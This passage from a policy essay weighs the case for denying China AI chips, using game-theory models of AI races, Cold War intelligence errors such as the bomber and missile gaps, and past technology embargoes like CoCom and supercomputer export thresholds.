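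Safety research can also backfire in the model. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version available has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the safest equilibrium of this example, neither state uses any version while one is behind, and if they draw level, they use only the version they understand better. If research lowers the 21 percent chance to 16 percent, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Large enough improvements do make the race safer, and the problem is smaller when enmity is high.

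Some supporters of denial want to use the time it gains for safety research. That research might succeed without making anyone safer if companies respond by releasing more powerful systems earlier, so these supporters would also need some limit on deployment.

A leader could also share technology with its rival instead of denying it access. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side has its own reason to keep the pact, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But when the prize for coming first is large, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. By changing that gap, denial might therefore make such a pact possible or impossible.

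### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want America to race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking), but argue that those premises count against racing.

The first premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That requires it to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. But a machine that can overpower the Chinese army could presumably overpower the American one too if people lose control of it, and a sudden leap makes loss of control more likely. If its makers do keep control, a handful of them will hold that power over their own country.

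The second premise is that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. China would then have a strong motive to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: China might not realise how important the technology is, America might keep the project secret, or China might think it could win. The premise rules out the first, and they consider the second very unlikely at the scale required. The third requires a close race, which means America can't be sure of winning.

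If these models are right, successful chip controls might make China less likely to win the AI race but more likely to attack. China has less reason to attack while it still expects to win, and the controls are meant to remove that expectation.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. On the reading of their payoff table that fits their text, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that even imperfect ways of checking on the other side would be enough. This conclusion depends heavily on the value given to racing alone, because a state that valued it at 11 instead of 2 would race whatever its rival did.

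Another of their examples shows how this could happen. America thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival builds the superintelligence, since a 10 percent chance of ruin is better than a 20 percent chance. But if America could reduce China's chance to 5 percent by withholding chips, the same government should hold back. Denial would then substitute for trust, provided America actually stopped once it felt safe.

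Katzke and Futerman's critique also applies only to people who expect AI to give a sudden and decisive advantage. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological lead, which need not involve such a race. Someone who wants chip controls so that China will have worse drones can accept the whole paper and still support the controls.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) agree that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but find that the trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations. Their paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win later. Whether it should race or pause depends on how bad losing control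 would be, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how large the gap between the two states is.

There is no export control in their model, but their formulas show what happens if something widens the gap. Suppose the loser gets nothing, losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate. The results are:

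| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses if the rival does | Pauses if the rival does | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Races | Races | 15% |
| 0.2 | Pauses | Races | About 6% |
| 0.4 | Pauses | Races | About 1% |

Equal rivals face a trust dilemma, and the chance of catastrophe is zero if they trust each other. When one rival is slightly ahead, that outcome is no longer possible, because the laggard has little to lose from a gamble and wants to race even if the leader pauses. The leader races in response. When the gap is larger, the leader can pause even though the laggard keeps racing recklessly, because the laggard seldom wins.

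Whether denial helps here depends on what the rivals would have done without it. If they would have paused together, any gap in the table makes catastrophe more likely. If they distrusted each other and would have raced anyway, a gap of 0.2 reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6. The benefit also requires the leader to pause, which these formulas predict but an actual American government might not do. Nobody knows how many months or chips correspond to a gap of 0.2, so Washington can't use the table to judge whether a given control would be large enough.

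Roussel and colleagues concede that treating a country as a single player leaves out its internal politics. A president facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. Their model also leaves out any middle course, such as continuing to develop AI while spending more on safety. Its players choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course.

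### How long a delay lasts

These models have a more serious gap for decisions about export controls, which is that a state cannot work harder in response to being cut off by its rival. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, let chance determine each side's capability before the race begins, while Stafford and colleagues assume that both states learn at a fixed rate. Whether a control is effective depends largely on this response, so it needs to be calculated separately.

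In an invented example, America leads China by eight months, and that lead would hold steady without any controls. A chip ban then immediately sets China back by 12 months. China responds by building chip factories, writing more efficient software and smuggling. It wins back two months in the first year, four in the second, six in the third and eight in the fourth.

| End of year | Months won back so far | Net delay | American lead |
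|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 | 6 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 12 | None | 8 months |
| 4 | 20 | −8 months | None |

The net gain disappears after three years, and after four the ban has erased the lead America started with. If the response is half as strong, the gain lasts almost four and a half years, exactly as long as if the original delay were doubled to 24 months. A government that can't tighten its ban might therefore do just as well by provoking a weaker response, for example by leaving China some legal way to get computing power.

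The value of the ban depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives at the end of the second year, America has a lead of 14 months instead of eight. If it arrives at the end of the fourth year, America has no lead. People who accept every number in the table may therefore still disagree about chip controls, only because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

The fourth row also rests on an assumption that Amodei would reject. If China is only replacing the chips it can no longer buy, its recovery should stop once it has made up the 12 months. The ban then becomes useless after the third year but does not harm America's lead. The net delay can become negative only if the ban leads China to build factories or develop skills it would not otherwise have had, as Jensen Huang believes it does.

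No one could tell from early results who was right. A government that assessed this ban after one year would find a net delay of ten months and would probably call it a success, even if the ban would cause it to lose the lead three years later.

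## How earlier fears of a rival's progress compared with the facts

A government that restricts access because a rival is close has to judge the rival's progress from outside, often while the rival hides or exaggerates it. For older cases, archives and inspections have since shown how accurate these judgements were. America and its allies overestimated the German atomic bomb, Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and Japanese AI, but underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and Iraq's nuclear programme.

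### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The worry was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. America eventually responded with the Manhattan Project. Physicists in America and Britain also stopped publishing their work on fission, an access restriction that was voluntary at first.

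By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never built the enormous factories needed to make one. The Allies didn't know this, and they sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a prominent German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 the mission found the last German reactor in a cave in Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which American physicists had managed in December 1942.

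The American atomic bomb project and its secrecy outlasted the fear of a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, but almost nobody followed him. The United States dropped its bombs on Japan, though Japanese progress had never been the reason for building them. In 1946 Congress made atomic secrecy permanent, even towards Britain.

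The physicists' silence may have been worthwhile anyway. In 1940 Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure, and their programme came to rely on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies attacked. Historians disagree about how much the graphite mistake mattered. But withholding the result did little harm, and it could have mattered a great deal if Germany had tried harder.

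### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American military attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers flying past in groups of ten, nine and nine. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union owned about twice as many as it showed. But according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten planes had apparently flown past repeatedly, though nobody has confirmed this.

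Advocates of air power had been calling for more American bombers since at least 1948 (Arms Control Wonk blog, 2012), and they pressed much harder after the air show. In 1956, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection that the CIA published with the Kennedy Library, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains where this number came from. Air Force analysts estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory that made the Bisons. They assumed that it ran two shifts, grew steadily more efficient and produced planes in batches of ten, and that the Soviet Union would soon open a second factory. They also believed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so their forecast seemed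 to confirm an intention they had already assumed.

CIA economists checked the Air Force's estimate of Soviet bomber production by reading tail numbers in photographs. They found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, so it was producing about half as many as the Air Force thought. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compares two forecasts of how many heavy bombers and tankers the Soviet Union would have in 1960. The 1957 estimate was 400 to 600, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 200.

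The fear had already led Congress, in 1956, to vote the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane then helped the White House refuse further requests for B-52 bombers, according to *Metz, France*, a page on a museum's website. But the U-2 was secret, so officials could not explain why their figures had dropped, and some members of Congress suspected a political motive.

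### The missile gap

As the bomber forecast was proving wrong, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed. Kaplan argues that no solid evidence supported this number and that the Air Force had carried it over from bombers to missiles.

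Later forecasts counted launchers, because a missile without one is no immediate threat. An internal CIA history in Bird and Bird compares the forecast approved in February 1960 with what analysts later established:

| | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
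| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

For mid-1961 the agencies' forecast was at least 35 times too high.

By August 1958 the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of America's Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so he concluded that the CIA was missing most of the Soviet tests. The CIA gradually concluded instead that there were few missiles. In 1960 a group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the known test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them.

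The Air Force replied, correctly, that spy planes had not photographed much of the country. Some officers claimed that the missiles were in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Because they took the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles were hidden, only photographs of nearly the whole country could settle the argument.

Many people stood to gain from the alarm. The Air Force could expect a bigger budget and Lanphier's employer more contracts, and Democratic senators such as Stuart Symington and John Kennedy could use the issue against Eisenhower. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also gained, and claimed in 1959 to be mass-producing ICBMs. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from low estimates of Soviet ICBMs, yet their estimates were the closest to the truth. Other officials discounted those estimates because of this interest, and because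 the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

The forecasts also lost their caveats as they were passed on. One forecast, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, called its figures for later years "highly tentative" and gave none beyond 1963. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, mostly saw only the Air Force's numbers. They thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles, and did not know that some agencies expected 50. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the influence of Soviet successes in missiles and space. That conclusion is convenient for the CIA, though Kaplan's account partly supports it.

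Satellites ended the dispute over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June 1961 the official estimate for that summer was still 50 to 100 launchers. By 21 September it had fallen to 10 to 25, and even that was too high. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which gave the September figure, attributes the change partly to the first positive identification of Soviet bases for long-range missiles.

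By then America had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably by 1959. The correction gave the Kennedy administration grounds to rethink which weapons to buy, but the administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union overtook that force around 1970, much later than forecasters had expected. Some of its growth may have been a response to America's build-up, but Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, so the forecasters were less wrong about its ambitions.

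### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The nearest precedent within AI was American concern about Japan, an ally. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which were meant to use many processors at once to draw logical inferences and eventually to understand ordinary language. Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips, so people took the plan seriously. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that America could lose its lead in computing.

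The American defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, planning to spend about $1 billion over ten years on AI and fast computers. American companies set up a joint research centre in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Britain started the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid a little over half.

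When the main Japanese project ended in 1992, it had built working parallel computers and trained many researchers. But its machines had found almost no commercial use and could not understand language as the planners had hoped. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special machines for logic were hardly worth buying. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The Western programmes mostly ended too, more because their own results disappointed and budgets tightened than because Japan had failed. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s, and Alvey got no full successor. The change to antitrust law survived, and Congress extended it in 1993. These responses were mainly ways to spend money at home, so they produced some useful research even though the alarm was false. An export control prompted by a false alarm instead results in lost sales and perhaps a new foreign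 competitor.

Japan's planners had been quite open about what they wanted. The mistake was to treat an ambitious official plan as a forecast.

### Threats that governments underestimated

In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before analysts had finished confirming the test, the CIA repeated the same dates in another paper. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected the American monopoly to last perhaps 20 years. American officials had overestimated how scarce uranium was in the Soviet Union, and they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned.

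This error also shaped policy. Congress had written the secrecy law of 1946 partly to protect America's nuclear monopoly, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The surprise then pushed America to expand its military. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the rapid build-up that followed, driven partly by the Korean War, was never fully reversed.

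Before the Gulf War of 1991, American analysts generally thought Iraq was five to ten years from a nuclear weapon. In the late 1980s the American government approved hundreds of licences to sell Iraq dual-use goods. After the war, international inspectors found a large secret programme, including a method of enriching uranium that America had abandoned decades earlier and that few people were looking for. Some thought Iraq might have been only a year or two from a bomb. Supplier countries responded in 1992 by agreeing on stricter controls for dual-use goods, and in this case the evidence justified them.

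Dick Cheney had been secretary of defence during the 1991 Gulf War. In August 2002, as vice president, he cited the earlier underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme as a reason to distrust reassuring estimates of its progress. That October American intelligence made the opposite error, judging that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. America invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors later found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

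Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had warned about American vulnerability in the 1950s, showed in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers made after 1961 had repeatedly been too low.

### Why famous mistakes prove little about the next alarm

Historians write about these six cases because the forecasts failed, and they seldom write books about accurate forecasts. The count of four overestimates and two underestimates therefore does not mean that two in three alarms are false.

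Some errors also take longer to discover than others. An atomic test exposes an underestimate at once, while an overestimate may last until somebody photographs or occupies the country. Outsiders may never learn that a rival secretly came close to a weapon and then stopped, and the Soviet Union hid most of a vast biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. A sound warning can also look foolish afterwards if the response to it prevented the danger.

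The cases help show what outsiders find hard to judge. In 1959 a panel of experts advising the CIA correctly estimated that the Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead. The panel also had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy this missile, and thought the country might have 400 to 500 ICBMs ready by late 1962. The panel could work out the missile's weight from test flights, but could not learn from them that Moscow had decided to build only a handful. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer on ICBMs, mostly because they started from different assumptions.

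### What China is trying to do

American analysts in the 1950s lacked good evidence about Soviet missiles, but some of the equivalent evidence about Chinese AI is public. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can test them. By the summer of 2026, those models were months behind the American frontier. Outsiders can't test what companies keep private, but the fear that China is close clearly has a better basis than the fear of a missile gap had. However, China's closeness is weak evidence of whether it is racing to AGI.

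The case that China isn't racing to build AGI rests largely on what its government has published and built. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan is about using AI across industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also suggests a technology with many uses more than it suggests a machine that surpasses people.

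The article's writer also co-wrote a paper that criticises the race narrative, and the specialists it relies on mostly share that view. Published plans can also mislead. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have, and Moscow kept its biological weapons secret. But a Five-Year Plan sets the work of a very large number of officials, so leaving out the country's most urgent goal would be strange.

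Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which it describes as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is better evidence than the wording of a plan, because large data centres, like the construction workers in Inlow's example, are hard to hide. It does not rule out a race among companies, though, since American companies reached the frontier without the government pooling their chips and Chinese companies could try to do the same.

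Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide the future would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. There are some signs of growing caution. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit America, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. But a country might guard against losing people and secrets for purely commercial reasons.

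The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer doubts that they have the money, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Using Zhipu as the example favors Transformer's argument, because Alibaba is much larger. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is still far less than the largest American companies are spending together.

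The Chinese state is also funding the industry. Investment funds owned by local governments, including those of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, have invested in Zhipu, and in 2024 the central government set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the chip industry. This shows that the government wants strong AI companies and a domestic supply of chips, but it would want both whether it was aiming for superintelligence or for better factories. American export controls gave it another reason to want its own chips.

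The companies' ties to the military are harder to establish. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that China's most advanced AI developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. Both accounts could be partly right, since an army can use a model that a company built for civilian customers, especially if the weights are public.

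One early claim about Chinese intentions looks doubtful. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. But China did publish a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and its companies have since come most of the way toward that goal.

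China in 2026 is demonstrably close to the United States in AI, but its government does not seem to be racing. The best guess is that several Chinese companies want AGI, while the state mainly wants the economic and military benefits of whatever they produce. None of the older cases had this combination. Nazi Germany had largely given up on a bomb and was nowhere near one. Khrushchev wanted missiles but had only four launchers. The Soviet Union in 1949 and Iraq in 1990 were both determined to build a bomb and were closer to one than America thought.

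The condition of nearness and intent is therefore only partly supported, because there is fairly good evidence that China is close but not that its government is leading a race to AGI. A supporter of denial can reply that intentions can change faster than industrial capacity. If Beijing decided next year that AGI was decisive, it would already have capable companies, trained engineers and a growing chip industry, so there would be little time to react. Rendall and colleagues also worry about such a change of mind, but they think American talk of a race could cause it.

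## What past technology embargoes did to the rival and to the state that imposed them

The United States has withheld technology from other countries since 1946, so past cases give some idea of how long an embargo delays its target and how it harms the country that imposes it. But nobody can observe what the targeted countries would have done with free access, so every estimate of a delay is partly a guess.

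### The bomb that Britain built anyway

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, made it a crime to pass secret information about nuclear weapons to foreigners. It made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that the two countries would keep collaborating after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about the promise.

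In January 1947 a handful of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, had made it harder for Britain to get one any other way. But the act was not the only cause, because the British government had approved a reactor to make plutonium before Congress passed it. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the ministers acted on an almost instinctive belief that a great power must have the new weapon. In 1949 the two governments discussed pooling their work and keeping some American-made bombs in Britain, but the talks ended after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in early 1950.

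Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, seven years after America and three years after the Soviet Union. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, and he and his colleagues knew a good deal about designing a plutonium bomb. They lacked factories and had to work out much of the engineering again themselves. The American embargo under the 1946 McMahon Act probably delayed Britain's bomb by a few years.

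The embargo also had a downside for the United States. American bomb-makers needed uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had a claim to part of it under wartime arrangements. To get more of the ore, the United States agreed in January 1948 to resume a limited exchange of information with Britain.

Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in 1957, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. In July 1958 Congress allowed the president to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met. Britain then based a warhead on an American design, and in 1962 arranged to buy American Polaris missiles. America's refusal to share its designs had made Britain more self-sufficient, but the later sharing made it dependent on America. Supporters of a diffusion strategy would predict this, but Britain was an ally that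 wanted to rely on America.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris called CoCom. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use goods. Before a government let a company sell a sensitive item to the Soviet bloc, it had to ask the other members, and any of them could object. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so each member enforced the lists through its own laws.

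The members did not always agree. During the Korean War they put China under a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union. The European members and Japan dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1958, but the United States kept sweeping ones until 1971, according to Kot's *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025). For those 13 years, China could buy goods from America's allies that the United States refused to sell it.

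The best evidence that CoCom worked comes from computing. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, and judged the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". The fastest Soviet computer to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could perform 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, released about ten years earlier, in 1976, had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

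It is less clear how much of this lag the embargo caused. Soviet factories made poor chips, so designers tried to compensate by joining many slow processors, and the resulting machines seldom met their users' needs. In the late 1960s the Soviet government had also decided to copy an IBM product line, which committed much of the industry to following several years behind IBM. In 1987 a US National Academies panel estimated that the West was five to ten years ahead in technology. The panel doubted that more Western technology would help the Soviet Union close much of the gap, as long as the West kept innovating. If the panel was right, the embargo mostly protected a lead that had other causes.

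The Soviet Union also stole embargoed technology or bought it from sellers willing to break the rules. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard several large computer-guided milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The companies told their governments that the equipment was a simpler kind they were allowed to sell. An employee of a Japanese trading company told CoCom about the deal in 1985.

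American officials blamed the sale of embargoed Toshiba machines to the Soviet Union for a new generation of quieter Soviet submarines, which were harder to track. But the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow, had probably alerted the Soviet navy to how easily Americans could hear them. Congress punished Toshiba with trade sanctions, and Japan made its penalties tougher. One dishonest sale was enough to break the embargo, even though few companies could make such machines and their governments all supported it.

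### What the embargo cost

*Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by a National Academies panel, estimated that American technology companies lost $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and the country lost 188,000 jobs because of US export controls, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The estimated loss rose to $17.1 billion when effects on other businesses were included.

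Lost export sales overstate the loss to a country, because the people and factories that would have made the exports can make something else, though less profitably. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, suggests that the national loss is probably between 5 and 35 percent of the lost sales. At that rate, $9.3 billion in lost sales would have cost the American economy between $0.5 billion and $3.3 billion. This estimate leaves out any harm to innovation. Companies at the technological frontier often need customers worldwide to pay for their research, but Elwell considers the long-run effect very uncertain.

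The Pentagon estimated that getting the forbidden technology would save the Soviet military $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and that America would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. If so, the embargo saved more than it cost. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites another Pentagon estimate, that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The panel distrusted these figures, and the Pentagon declined to show it the data behind them. Whether CoCom was worth its cost was therefore an argument mainly about a benefit that outsiders couldn't check.

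Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defence who oversaw the controls, dismissed the panel as a group of interested parties, since it included executives of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. He had a point, but a former Air Force chief of staff led it, and its members included a former secretary of defence and a former director of the National Security Agency.

The panel's most worrying evidence came from Europe, where it repeatedly heard that companies were switching to non-American suppliers. Delays and paperwork were part of the reason. More important, Europeans had come to see the United States as unreliable after it tried to control sales of oil and gas equipment over its allies' strong objections. The panel thought strict American controls could improve security only where the United States alone had the technology, which was true of fewer and fewer products. It wanted the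 United States to control roughly what its allies controlled.

### Where to draw the line on supercomputers

Computers were a special problem for CoCom because they improved so quickly. Rules about them need a threshold, and one that covers only supercomputers one year may cover office equipment a few years later. Goodman and colleagues developed a method for choosing a threshold in a study funded by the Department of Commerce. They measured speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

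The study began with a lower bound, the computing speed that a hostile country could get whatever Washington did. This is the speed of the fastest machines it already has or the fastest on the world market that nobody can keep from it, whichever is higher. A computer is hard to control if it is small, if dealers have sold thousands of them, if used ones are easy to find, or if its owner can upgrade it. In 1995 a buyer could get a basic Silicon Graphics server for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add enough processors to exceed the official threshold. The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

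To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked people who ran military programs how slow a computer could be and still be useful for their work. A computer that takes a month to break a code is little help if the message is needed tomorrow. Important uses clustered at about 7,000 Mtops, including radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, and again at about 10,000, including military weather forecasts. If the threshold is higher than an important use requires, the rival can buy computers for that use. Setting it below the lower bound inconveniences exporters without stopping anyone. No threshold is worth having if the lower bound has already passed what every important use requires.

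The official threshold in mid-1995 was 1,500 Mtops. The lower bound was then between 4,000 and 5,000 Mtops, so a sensible threshold could still have been set between that bound and about 7,000.

| Year | Official threshold (Mtops) | Fastest uncontrollable machine (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| 1995 | 1,500 | About 4,200 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in China, 2,000 for military ones | About 4,800 (forecast) |
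| 1997 | Unchanged | About 7,600 (forecast) |
| 2000 | 28,000 for countries of concern | Over 16,000 (forecast) |

The new 1996 threshold for civilian buyers was about right, but according to the forecast it would be obsolete the following year. The threshold for military buyers was too low from the start. Officials had to raise the original figure more than 140-fold in less than ten years. By the end of 2000, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had called the system ineffective in *Export Controls*, because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers to get performance above the limit. The Stanford study had already found that about two-thirds of the military research programs it examined could run adequately on such clusters, and that controls on computers could no longer stop a country from designing a simple nuclear weapon.

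In the 1980s India bought an American Cray computer for its weather bureau, but the safeguards attached to the sale kept other scientists from using it. Partly because of such constraints, Indian engineers built their own supercomputer, the Param 8600, from processors that anyone could buy, and introduced it in 1992. By 1995 more than 30 Param machines were running, some of them in Canada, Germany and Britain. India had become a small exporter of the kind of machine America had restricted, though its engineers still depended on Western chips.

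Some politicians thought the controls had become too loose. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* concluded that China was using such machines for work on nuclear weapons, and that recent purchases from America had greatly increased its computing power. This is compatible with the Stanford study, because a computer can be useful to weapon designers even if it is impossible to withhold. An imperfect control may also be worth something if it makes a rival pay more, wait longer and do without the seller's help, but Goodman and colleagues thought those handicaps shrank quickly below the lower bound. The cost to sellers remained, because workstation manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales in its first two years and could lose several months of that time waiting for a licence.

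### The same method applied to an AI model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule that controlled model weights, set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The lower bound is the number of operations used to train the largest model that a hostile country could train or download. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold was about 2.6 times this lower bound, so it passed the first part of the test.

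It did worse on the second part, because nobody had shown that any particular dangerous use required a model trained with 10^26 operations. The number of operations is also a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many as Llama used, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek published in December 2024. Mtops had a similar weakness, since two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in memory and in how quickly their processors exchanged data. The rules on AI chips also share this weakness. The IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that a chip America had allowed Nvidia to sell to China was 20 percent faster than a banned one at running finished models.

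The upper bound also falls over time. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would take about 10^25 by the spring of 2027. Officials would have to lower the threshold to keep catching that ability, but better open-weight models would give them reason to raise it, so within a few years there might be no useful threshold left.

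### Satellites without American parts

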